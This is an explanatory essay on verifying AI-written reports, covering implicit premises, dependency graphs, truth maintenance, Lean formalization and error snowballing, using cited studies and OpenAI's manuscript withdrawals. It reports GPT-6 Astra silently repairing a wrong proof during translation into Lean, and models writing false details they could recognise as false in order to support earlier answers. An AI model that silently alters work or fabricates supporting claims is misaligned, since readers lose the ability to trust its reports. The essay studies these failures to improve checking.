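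The usual lesson is that an argument needs rules of inference as well as premises, and that adding premises cannot replace the rules. This settles the logical puzzle, but a checker still has to decide when to stop looking for unstated claims. Feng and Hunter's results don't show a natural place to stop, because the solver found more valid arguments with each statement the model added, up to the maximum of three statements.

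A workable rule is to pursue a premise only if its falsity would change a conclusion. This ends Carroll's regress after one step. C, the premise that A and B together imply Z, is worth checking because Z loses its support if C is false. D, the premise that A, B and C together imply Z, needs no checking because it is true by logic alone.

Almost any premise could be false in some far-fetched way, so anyone applying the rule should also ask how wrong a premise would have to be to change the conclusion, and whether an error that large is plausible. In the cabin report, a conversion loss above 10% overturns C6, and such a loss is plausible enough to look up. The record of sunless spells might be wrong by ten minutes, but the report claims a margin of four hours, so checking the weather station's clock is unnecessary.

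In their definition of a good question, Chen and colleagues similarly require that the answer change the reader's belief about the claim. They also found that irrelevant questions made verdict predictions worse. When they predicted PolitiFact's six-level verdicts on 50 claims from the share of questions answered "yes", the F1 was 0.30. It rose to 0.46 after one of them removed the unrelated questions, which averaged only 0.3 per claim.

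Their data also suggest that each claim raises a limited number of relevant questions. When two annotators worked on the same claim, only 18.4% of one annotator's questions had no match in the other's. But both had read PolitiFact's justification, which had already identified the relevant issues, so they probably agreed more than they would have without it.

### When the checker is the one in error

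Extracting more premises gives the verifier more chances to be wrong. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) measured this problem in question answering by language models in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. A question may contain a false presupposition, as in "When did Australia win the men's football World Cup?" A common remedy is to extract the presuppositions, check each one and correct any false ones before answering.

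On four benchmarks, the methods that caught more false presuppositions generally handled ordinary questions worse, because they "corrected" presuppositions that were true. Many benchmarks hide this cost because questions with false presuppositions are more common in them than in real use. Wang and colleagues labeled 100 questions from real conversations and found a false presupposition in only about 13%. They then combined the scores on the two kinds of question in that proportion:

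$$\text{overall score} = 0.13 \times \text{score on false} + 0.87 \times \text{score on true}$$

By this measure, the best method was to answer the question directly, with no checking at all.

To find the cause, they skipped the extraction step and gave the verifiers presuppositions already known to be true or false. Here are some of the results on questions about cancer and on simple factual questions built from a database:

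| Verifier and evidence | Cancer: false ones rejected | Cancer: true ones accepted | Factual: false ones rejected | Factual: true ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no evidence | 93% | 32.8% | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31.0% | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, four retrieved passages | 94% | 42.2% | 95.0% | 44.3% |

The verifiers rejected nearly all the false presuppositions, but also many true ones. The best result came from Gemini 3 Flash with web search on factual questions. At those rates, if a text contained 100 presuppositions, 13 of them false, the verifier would catch 12 of the false ones and wrongly reject about 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its objections would be mistaken. Letting the model reason before answering did not help, and it increased false alarms on the cancer questions.

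These were small or fast models, and the presuppositions came from questions generated for benchmarks rather than from machine-written reports. A stronger verifier with better sources might accept more of the true presuppositions. But Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to verifiers rejecting whatever they cannot prove, which would be a particular problem for implicit claims. Writers leave claims unstated partly because they are obvious, and few web pages confirm obvious claims.

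It is therefore safer for a checker to label each implicit claim true, false or unresolved, and to object to the text only when evidence contradicts a claim. A claim that is merely unproven is unresolved, and the checker should present it to the reader as a condition on the conclusion. In the cabin report, the checker would tell the owner that no generator is needed provided that conversion losses stay below 10%, the battery starts full and nothing else is running.

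The checker should also list inferred claims separately from stated ones and record the words that gave rise to each. If nobody can point to those words, or to the conclusion that needs the claim as a premise, the checker has probably invented it. If the verifier marks most of the inferred claims false, that is also a warning sign, and the first step is to test the verifier on presuppositions known to be true.

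## Mapping which claims rest on which and tracing a false premise

After finding a false claim, a checker has to identify the other claims that depend on it. One wrong figure in a report can undermine the report's recommendation even if every later line follows correctly from the line before.

The wrong figure is a native error, a mistake in the claim or inference itself. The recommendation is an inherited error, a conclusion that follows validly from a false premise.

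To trace inherited errors, the checker needs the text's dependency graph. The one for the invented cabin report has five arrows:

- from C1 (the refrigerator draws 60 W) to C2 (it uses 1.44 kWh a day)
- from C2 and C3 (the battery holds 2.4 kWh) to C4 (the battery runs it for 40 hours)
- from C4 and C5 (the longest sunless spell is 36 hours) to C6 (no generator is needed)

No arrows lead to C1, C3 or C5, so nothing else in the report supports them and the checker has to look them up. The other three are inferences, which the checker can test against their premises.

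### Finding the premises of a step

Anyone can draw that graph by hand, but in a long text a language model has to propose the arrows. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) do this for worked solutions to mathematics problems in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. Their method, PARC, first finds the premises of every step and then uses them to look for errors.

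They define the premises of a step $s_i$ as a set $\mathcal{P}_i$ of earlier steps with two properties. Let $F(s_i \mid \mathcal{P})$ be 1 if a verifier can check the step using only the set $\mathcal{P}$, and 0 if it can't. Then:

$$F(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i) = 1$$

$$F(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s_j \in \mathcal{P}_i$$

The first line requires the set to be sufficient, and the second requires it to be minimal, so that removing any member makes the step impossible to check. C2 and C3 together are enough to check C4, but neither is enough alone. Adding C1 would make the set no longer minimal, because C2 already contains everything C4 needs from C1.

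A step can have more than one such set. C1 and C3 would also be enough to derive C4, since 2,400 Wh divided by 60 W is 40 hours. The checker should then record the set that the text itself uses, which is usually clear from the wording.

Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of using a model to find the premises of a new step. In the first, they gave the model the question, all the steps so far and the new step, and it listed all the premises at once. In the second, the model judged separately whether each earlier step was a premise of the new one. The second method requires a judgment for every pair of steps, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so 10 steps make 45 pairs and 200 claims make 19,900.

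Asking pair by pair was also less accurate overall. Here are GPT-4o's results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Precision is the share of proposed premises that are correct, and recall is the share of correct premises that the model finds.

| Type of solution | All at once: precision | All at once: recall | Pair by pair: precision | Pair by pair: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.4% | 93.7% | 75.3% | 99.0% |
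| Wrong | 85.0% | 95.0% | 67.7% | 92.7% |
| Correct, then altered to contain an error | 83.4% | 94.7% | 67.3% | 79.4% |

When the models judged pairs, they often counted the premises of a premise as direct premises, as if C1 had its own arrow to C6. Pair-by-pair questions found almost every premise in the correct solutions, but they found fewer premises than a single question did in solutions with errors, where a checker needs the graph most.

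### Checking each step against its premises

Once every step has its premises, PARC runs three checks:

1. A model looks at the step by itself for mathematical mistakes, such as a wrong sum.
2. The model looks at the step together with its premises, and nothing else from the solution, and decides whether the step is consistent with them.
3. A program follows the arrows. If a step passed both checks but at least one of its premises is incorrect, the program labels it an inherited error (the paper's term is "accumulation error").

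A step with an inherited error no longer counts as correct, so the steps that rest on it are labeled as having an inherited error too. If C1 in the cabin report is wrong, C2, C4 and C6 pass the first two checks and then get this label, while C3 and C5 stay unlabeled.

The second check hides the rest of the solution because irrelevant material makes language models worse at math word problems. The baseline in the experiments was a model that saw the whole solution so far and labeled the new step directly.

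For the tests, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) solved problems from GSM8K and three other collections, including MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o also planted errors in some correct solutions and adjusted the later steps to match. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference premises and error labels. Two authors checked 71 samples by hand and found discrepancies in 4 of the premise annotations and 5 of the error annotations. The reference annotations are therefore good but imperfect, and the scores partly measure agreement between models.

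With one question per step, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises on GSM8K and 90% on MATH, with precision of 86% and 69%, respectively. Model size mattered a lot. Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% on both, while Qwen 2.5 7B found only about 60%.

PARC's headline result is a gain of 6 to 16 percentage points in the accuracy of error identification, but the full results range more widely. Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 points on MATH, Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 on GSM8K, and GPT-4o gained between 4 and 11 depending on the dataset.

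An average over all steps hides where the gain comes from, because most models can already recognize correct steps. The next table covers only the GSM8K solutions that were wrong, and gives the share of each kind of step that the model labeled correctly:

| Model and what it sees | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
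| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

Without the graph, both models missed nearly nine in ten inherited errors. The graph helped a lot, but GPT-4o still missed more than half. A likely cause is that it overlooked so many native errors, since the program can only follow arrows from an error that the model has already found. Bad arrows are probably not the main cause, because GPT-4o found slightly fewer inherited errors (41.8%) when the researchers gave it the reference premises.

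With less context, the models also wrongly found errors in correct solutions more often. On correct MATH solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 90.6% to 51.0%. The drop seems acceptable for the large model but far too large to accept for the small one.

Planted errors were much easier to find than real ones. On GSM8K, when GPT-4o checked each step against its premises, it labeled 86.7% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 65.2% in solutions with real errors. A checker tested on mistakes inserted into good text will probably do worse in actual use.

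### Why a missed arrow costs more than a spare one

Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall the most important measure of a premise finder. If the model leaves out a necessary premise, the verifier can't confirm a sound step, and tracing an earlier error may miss later steps that depend on it. An unnecessary premise only gives the verifier one more line to read.

If the model misses the arrow from C4 to C6, the checker can look up the refrigerator, find that C1 is wrong, and follow the arrows to C2 and C4 without reaching C6. C6, the claim that the owner will act on, is then still marked as passing. An extra arrow from C5 to C4 does much less harm. Someone who corrected the weather record would recalculate the battery's running time unnecessarily and get 40 hours again.

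A model is also more likely to miss at least one arrow on a longer path. C1 reaches C6 through three arrows. If a model finds each arrow with 94% probability and its misses are independent, it will find all three 83% of the time. For a path of ten arrows, this falls to 54%, or to 35% if the model finds each arrow with only 90% probability. These figures are rough, because real misses probably cluster and a premise often reaches a conclusion by several paths. Still, a recall high enough for a six-line solution may be too low for a forty-page report.

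Marking dependencies that don't exist also causes problems. PARC works by hiding irrelevant lines from the verifier, so if a model labels everything a premise, the verifier sees those lines again. The checker also has to go over the whole text after every correction. One compromise is to keep doubtful dependencies when looking for claims to recheck and drop them when judging whether a particular step follows.

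### From worked solutions to reports

These tests used short solutions and models from 2024. Current models probably find premises more reliably, but better models won't remove all of the difficulty, because some of it comes from the texts themselves.

A worked solution puts its premises before its conclusions, so PARC looks for premises only among earlier steps. A report often opens with its recommendation and gives the reasons later, so a checker must also look for premises later in the text. A report may also state the same claim in both its summary and its main text. The dependency graph should treat the two statements as one node, or a correction to one will leave the other uncorrected.

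An unstated claim that a conclusion depends on should also get its own point in the graph. In the cabin report, "Conversion losses are below 10%" would become a third premise of C6.

Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-Math*, collected 2,894 graphs of mathematical solutions and found that the graphs for harder problems were larger and sparser, with more branching. They conclude that a model has to keep track of long dependencies and recombine separate results, and a checker has to do much the same.

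They also propose a test for unused steps. A solution is "logically closed" if every step except the final answer has at least one arrow leading out of it. If the answer is also correct, they call the solution "perfect reasoning".

One of their example problems is to count the integers $k$ from −300 to 300 for which the equation $2\log(x-1) = \log k$ has exactly one real solution $x$. The logarithms are defined only when $k > 0$ and $x > 1$. The equation then becomes $(x-1)^2 = k$, so $x = 1 \pm \sqrt{k}$, and only $1 + \sqrt{k}$ is greater than 1. Every positive $k$ in the range therefore gives exactly one solution, and the answer is 300.

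One solution falsely claims that there are always two values of $x$ and uses this to conclude that the answer is 0. Another makes the same claim, but then finds that $1 + \sqrt{k}$ is the only solution and correctly answers 300. A verifier that judges claims one by one would find the same false claim in both, even though nothing in the second solution depends on it.

Zhang and colleagues interpret such loose ends as signs that the model was searching among possibilities. They found that searching could raise the share of correct answers, while the models' ability to reason perfectly stayed similar. But the definition depends only on the arrows and the final answer, so a bad step that happens to lead to a correct answer could still pass.

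Claims that no other claim rests on matter less in a report, where many claims are there only to inform the reader. A recommendation that no claim supports is more worrying. So is a figure that the writer worked to establish but no conclusion uses, because it may contradict the recommendation.

### When C1 is wrong

Suppose the cabin's owner measures the refrigerator and finds that it doesn't draw 60 W. The arrows show that C2, C4 and C6 need attention, but what happens to them depends on the new figure. Leaving conversion losses aside for the moment, the results are:

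| | 60 W, as reported | 65 W | 90 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use (C2) | 1.44 kWh | 1.56 kWh | 2.16 kWh |
| Running time (C4) | 40 hours | 36.9 hours | 26.7 hours |
| Longest sunless spell (C5) | 36 hours | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| No generator needed (C6) | True | True | False |

PARC would give C6 the same label at 65 W and at 90 W, because C6 rests on a false premise in both cases. The label correctly describes the argument, but the owner can't tell from it whether to buy a generator.

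A claim that rests on a false premise loses that support but may still be true. Concluding from "if A, then B" and "A is false" that B is false is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. The checker should therefore recheck claims that depend on a false premise rather than automatically delete them or mark them false. Deletion can make sense in a filter that must keep only supported claims, which is how Rubin-Toles and colleagues use a similar graph. But it would leave the cabin's owner without a recommendation, even though the one in the report was correct.

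It helps to work out how wrong the premise would have to be for C6 to fail. C6 holds as long as the battery lasts at least 36 hours, which for 2.4 kWh means an average draw of at most 66.7 W. If the owner's meter is accurate only to within 5 W, a reading of 65 W doesn't show whether C6 holds.

Rechecking should also cover any conditions the checker attached earlier. At 60 W, the recommendation held for conversion losses of up to 10%. At 65 W, the refrigerator needs 2.34 kWh for 36 hours, so a loss of more than 2.5% makes C6 false. Almost any inverter loses more than that, so a small error in C1 matters here, but only in combination with a premise the report never stated.

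### Withdrawing a premise from a large graph

"A Truth Maintenance System" (Jon Doyle, 1979) describes a general procedure for this problem, developed in artificial intelligence research for programs that draw conclusions from assumptions they may later have to give up.

His system stores the reasons for each claim, which he calls justifications. In the simplest case, a justification is a set of other claims that together support the claim. A claim is "in" if it has at least one justification whose members are all in, and "out" otherwise. There is currently no reason to believe a claim that is out, but it isn't necessarily false, so a claim and its denial can both be out.

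Simplified a little, the system withdraws a premise in four steps:

1. Mark the premise as out.
2. Follow the arrows and suspend every claim that currently rests on it, directly or through other claims.
3. Look for a suspended claim that has a different justification whose members are all in. Mark that claim as in, and keep looking, since it may restore others.
4. When there are no more to restore, mark the remaining suspended claims as out.

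If the owner withdraws C1, the system suspends C2, C4 and C6, then marks all three "out" because none has another justification. C3 and C5 stay "in". A measurement of 65 W would then give new values for the daily use and the running time, which would justify C6 again. A measurement of 90 W would instead justify denying C6.

The third step matters when a claim has two independent supports. Suppose the invented report also says that the cabin stands empty, with the refrigerator switched off, during the months when long sunless spells occur. This supports C6 regardless of the refrigerator's power draw, so the third step restores C6 after C1 is withdrawn, without any new measurement.

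PARC would probably mislabel C6 in this case, because its program marks a step if any premise is incorrect. That is right when the step needs all its premises, but wrong when either of two sets of premises would be enough to support it. A drawing with plain arrows can't show the difference, so the checker has to record which premises belong to the same argument.

Two reasons can also look independent when they aren't. For example, the second reason might be an electrician's advice that the battery would be enough. If the electrician relied on the same 60 W figure, withdrawing C1 should remove that support too.

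Johan de Kleer's "An Assumption-based TMS" (1986) describes a system that labels each claim with the sets of basic assumptions that are enough to derive it. If the second reason for C6 is the empty cabin, C6 has two sets, {C1, C3, C5} and {the cabin is empty in those months}. Withdrawing C1 removes every set that contains it, which leaves the second set to support C6. If the second reason is the electrician, both sets contain C1, so C6 loses all its support. This method also lets someone compare many scenarios without starting again each time, though the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

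Doyle's second step suspends all the dependents before looking for other support, so that two claims cannot remain accepted only because each supports the other. For example, a machine-written summary might say that the battery is large enough because no generator is needed, and a later section might say that no generator is needed because the battery is large enough. If the system reconsidered the claims one at a time, each would still have the other as a reason. When both are suspended, neither can support the other, and the system accepts neither unless it finds other support.

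Truth maintenance accepts the justifications it is given without testing whether the inferences hold. For ordinary prose, where a language model has guessed which claims depend on which, the result is only as reliable as those guesses. Truth maintenance is mainly useful for making sure that nobody overlooks a claim that rests on a false premise.

Rechecking can often stop early, because if a claim comes out exactly as before, there is no need to recheck the claims that rest only on it. In the 65 W case, if losses are small enough, C6 is unchanged, so a later suggestion to spend the generator money on insulation can stand. But C4 has changed from 40 hours to 36.9, so any other passage that uses the 40-hour figure needs correcting.

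### Texts that state their own links

A reader doesn't have to guess the arrows between claims if the writer supplies them. In "How to Write a Proof" (1995), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommends numbering every step and naming the earlier steps and assumptions that justify it. Someone requesting a report from a language model could ask for the same thing, with C6 marked "from C4 and C5". The model may list the wrong premises, but checking its list is easier than working out the premises from the text.

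Proof assistants go further by checking every inference in a proof. In Lean, a proof assistant and programming language for mathematics, the author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in formal code. An author can leave a gap only by marking it with "sorry" or adding an axiom, and anyone can search the code for both. If someone changes a lemma (a smaller result used in a proof), Lean rechecks the proofs that depend on it and rejects any that no longer work.

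A writer could translate the cabin argument into a formal statement, with $P$ for the power in watts, $E$ for the energy in watt-hours and $T$ for the sunless spell in hours:

$$P = 60,\; E = 2400,\; T = 36 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{E}{P} > T$$

Lean would correctly accept a proof of this, but the proof doesn't show that the refrigerator draws 60 W or that $E/P > T$ means the same as "No generator is needed". The formula omits conversion losses, so even a perfect proof of it doesn't account for them.

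Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its proof may differ from the one in the text. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the theorem that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, so Lean accepted the code although the written argument was wrong.

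Models can make the same silent repairs when they reword claims for fact-checking, but repairs are harder to notice in a formal proof because people tend to treat the proof as final.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much larger text. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and published a written proof with Lean code. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest results in the Lean code need five, so they are weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

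They claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

How much this matters depends on the reader. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can check that the formal statement matches the written one and then rely on Lean, but someone who wants to use the lemma with four derivatives in their own work has to check the written argument, because the code doesn't cover it.

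Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a task no program can always solve. No method can therefore work on every possible text, but one could still translate an ordinary paper well. Their examples are more useful to a checker than their theorem.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI provided a larger test of this on October 6, 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, and a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Many of the manuscripts therefore depend on one another.

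Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in these 700 AI-generated works have formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

The first errors came to light within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error in one manuscript invalidated an argument there and a construction that two dependent manuscripts used. OpenAI withdrew all three. The error was native to the first manuscript and inherited by the other two, so a reader who checked only the internal reasoning of a dependent manuscript might have found nothing wrong.

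Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts.

The withdrawals show that the published arguments no longer support the three results, though the results may be true. In Doyle's terms, the results are "out". Withdrawing the manuscripts was still reasonable, because a mathematical paper is supposed to prove its results, and without a proof they are only conjectures. A report on a cabin is different, because the owner needs an answer even if the argument fails.

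OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, and clarified what the results assume and depend on. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, wasn't surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts, and said that OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs.

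Later reviews have been mixed. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, counted 719 manuscripts still published at the end of October. By late November, Infobae reports, some of these had needed corrections for errors that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which were the majority.

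The Navier–Stokes case suggests some caution about the rest as well. Lean rejects a proof if a sign error makes an inference invalid, but the error can remain in the accompanying prose if the model corrected it only in the code. Reading the prose is slow and sometimes impossible. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

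OpenAI keeps the earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public. This preserves the historical record, but someone may build on a version with a known error and see no sign of it in their own work. To catch the error, they would need to record which version each of their results rests on and check for corrections. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI says its future releases should describe how the proofs depend on one another. A mathematician who finds a mistake in one manuscript could then go straight to the others that use the faulty result. In October, the main guide to the collection was a list of abstracts about 40 pages long.

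## Choosing what to check first in a long text

Tracing which claims depend on a false premise shows what else needs rechecking, but someone has to find the false premise first, and a long text contains too many claims to check each one carefully. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators went through records of 20 research sessions by AI agents, each with about 286 claims and 155 planned actions. At 10 to 20 seconds per item, one pass took 25 to 50 hours. A checker who spent five minutes looking for evidence on each claim would need about 24 hours for a single session.

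What to check first depends on where errors start and how far they spread. The text around an error is worth checking closely, because a model that has written one false claim may become more likely to write another, even if neither depends on the other. Later claims that depend on the false one are also worth rechecking, because they may be wrong as a result. Researchers call both effects "snowballing", although the two require different checks.

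### Falsehoods that lead to more falsehoods

The term comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Over 95% of the time, the models answered in the first word, before showing any reasoning. ChatGPT got about 40% right and GPT-4 about 17%.

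Both models then supported their wrong answers with false details. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the team showed each false detail to the same model in a new conversation, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. So the models could usually identify these claims as false but wrote them anyway, probably because the claims were consistent with the answer already given.

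Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. Current models usually reason first, so the error rates from 2023 are weak evidence of how often they make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also chose questions that they expected to be too hard to answer in one step, and they only hypothesized that the same thing happens in open-ended writing.

Still, the study suggests that a verifier should judge a claim in a fresh conversation, with enough context to understand it but without the conclusion it supports. It also suggests that when a report opens with its recommendation, the verifier should be more suspicious of the reasons that follow, because the model may have written them to justify the recommendation.

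Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in longer answers. Four models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote about 401 topics, and a version of Claude with web search labeled each claim as supported or unsupported. The table gives the share of claims that were unsupported, depending on the label of the claim just before:

| Model size | All answers: after a supported claim | All answers: after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Mixed answers: after a supported claim | Mixed answers: after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
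|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 95% | 1.28 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 44% | 84% | 1.93 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 33% | 75% | 2.25 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 23% | 65% | 2.85 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Hard topics explain some of this. If a model has no information about a person, most of what it writes about them will be unsupported, so unsupported claims will appear next to each other even if none of them caused the next. Looking only at mixed answers, which contain both supported and unsupported claims, controls for this. The ratios in these answers are smaller, but they are still above 1 and still rise with model size.

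The larger models were more accurate in every column. But the gap between the two rates widened, from 6 percentage points to 21 in the mixed answers. So an unsupported claim from a better model is a stronger sign of other errors nearby, relative to that model's usual error rate.

The control for topic is only partial, because a single answer can have an easy half and a hard half. No human checked Claude's labels, and if its searches found nothing on some part of a topic, it would mark a whole run of neighboring claims as unsupported. The models in this comparison are far smaller than the ones people use to write reports. The ratios describe neighboring claims, so they can't show whether the second claim depends on the first.

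Chakrabarti also tested for a causal effect. Once a model had begun to err, a program steered it away from words on which its predictions differed unusually strongly from a larger model's. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%, which suggests that the later errors didn't come only from missing knowledge, though the larger model may have supplied some knowledge. Steering works only while the text is being written, so it can't help with a finished report.

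Some tools flag doubtful claims by asking a model the same thing repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary. One such tool's scores were 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. A checker who finds one unsupported claim should therefore still check the next few, even if the model seems confident about them.

The study also gives a reason against checking early claims first. In answers by the largest Qwen3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end. Min and colleagues saw a similar rise in biographies. Someone who wanted to find as many errors as possible would start from the end, so the reason to start with early claims has to be that more depends on them.

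### Errors early in the research

Zhan and colleagues looked for that kind of dependence in how deep research agents work. They collected 100 queries, choosing most of them because other agents had made errors on them, and altered 25 so that no answer existed. They then split each agent's visible plans and summaries into single actions and claims, and checked those.

Three of the six agents showed enough of their working to trace how errors spread. The researchers linked a later error to an earlier one if a language model judged that the earlier claim implied the later one, or if a planned action assumed a false claim. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the process. The third, an open-source agent from Salesforce, had fewer early sources of error, and over 40% of its errors came late.

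The 57% is a reason to check early claims, but it doesn't show that the first two agents make more mistakes early on, because an early error also has more text after it in which to spread. If errors occurred evenly throughout the process and any later error were equally likely to be linked to any earlier one, about 56% of the links would still start in the first third.

False claims also rarely spread this way. Across the five agents whose plans were visible, 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier false claim. The links between claims are uncertain too, because a later sentence that just repeats an earlier error would count as a consequence of it.

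"Early" here means early in the agent's work, which a reader usually can't see from the finished report. A fact from the first search may appear in the last paragraph. Zhan and colleagues also found that agents used much less of the material they retrieved later, even when it was more relevant. If the agent's search history is available, the sources it read first are a good place to start checking, because the report may depend heavily on them.

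### Errors that several answers share

In most texts, nobody knows the true dependencies between claims. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using three invented companies with generated data, including customer reviews, advertising images and support documents. Agents received 58 questions about the companies, split across three briefs, and wrote one report per brief. The researchers knew which answers should build on which, so they could trace each failure to its origin.

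A detailed analysis covered four combinations of agent and model, with three runs each. Of all the points lost, 57.8% came from independent failures, which neither inherited an error nor passed one on. Another 13.3% came from root failures, which are errors that began in one answer and were reused in others, and 28.5% came from the answers that inherited those errors. The remaining 0.5% came from an answer that reused a result it had no reason to use.

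Each root error caused about two other answers to fail. In one case, an agent had to sort a travel agency's images by subject and found at most four of the six groups. Four later answers, on topics such as audiences and budgets, relied on the same groups and also failed.

But many answers passed despite a wrong premise. In the travel and customer support briefs, 29% to 64% of the answers graded on a root's result failed, depending on the agent. For example, one agent listed two real undocumented problems and two spurious ones, and a later answer that needed only the real ones got full marks. The number of claims that depend on a wrong claim is therefore an upper limit on how many it makes wrong, and someone still has to recheck them.

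The results are encouraging for anyone who can't check every answer. Only 15 of the 58 questions had results that other answers legitimately used. Checking those 15 answers would have caught all but one of the root errors. Root errors and the errors that followed from them accounted for about 42% of the lost points.

Root failures can determine which of two reports scores higher. Snowflake's CoCo and OpenAI's Codex both ran on the same OpenAI model. On the travel brief, CoCo lost 30% of the available points to independent failures, compared with 23% for Codex. But CoCo had no root failures, so its total loss was 30%, while Codex lost 41% overall.

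The errors that spread also differed in kind from those that did not. Misreading a question usually spoiled only that answer. Most of the points lost to root errors came from agents that extracted facts poorly from text or images, for instance by matching keywords instead of reading. So a checker should examine a report's categories and definitions as carefully as its figures, because a bad grouping can affect every comparison that uses it.

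The questions were designed to share results, so the 42% is specific to this benchmark. It is also measured in answers, each of which may contain many claims. Even on this benchmark, a checker who looks only at shared results would miss more than half of the losses.

### Checking figures before they turn into prose

An error also becomes harder to find as a text builds on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) set up a chain of four AI agents to write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each agent after the first sees only the previous one's output.

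In one example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and the writer attributes "significant cost headwinds" to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer has no source documents and approves the report as well reasoned.

The team planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output, changing most amounts by 15% to 40%. They then tried to detect the errors at each stage, using GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims without access to sources and a simple program to compare the numbers with reference values.

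| Text checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by comparing numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Report after review | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline happened in the first two handoffs, when figures became calculations and calculations became prose. Some of it may have a harmless cause, since a detector can't find a number that is no longer in the text. In a later experiment with a different model, nearly a third of the planted numbers had disappeared by the writer's report, even though nobody had checked anything. Conclusions drawn from the missing numbers may remain, however.

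The later experiment compared three ways of using the number-matching program. With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived in the final report. The figure was 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check after each handoff.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of timing. The checks between stages passed corrections to the next agent, but no agent was left to fix the errors found by the check at the end. An end check followed by a rewrite would presumably have done better. Even with the corrections, the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one in about a third of the cases caught between stages.

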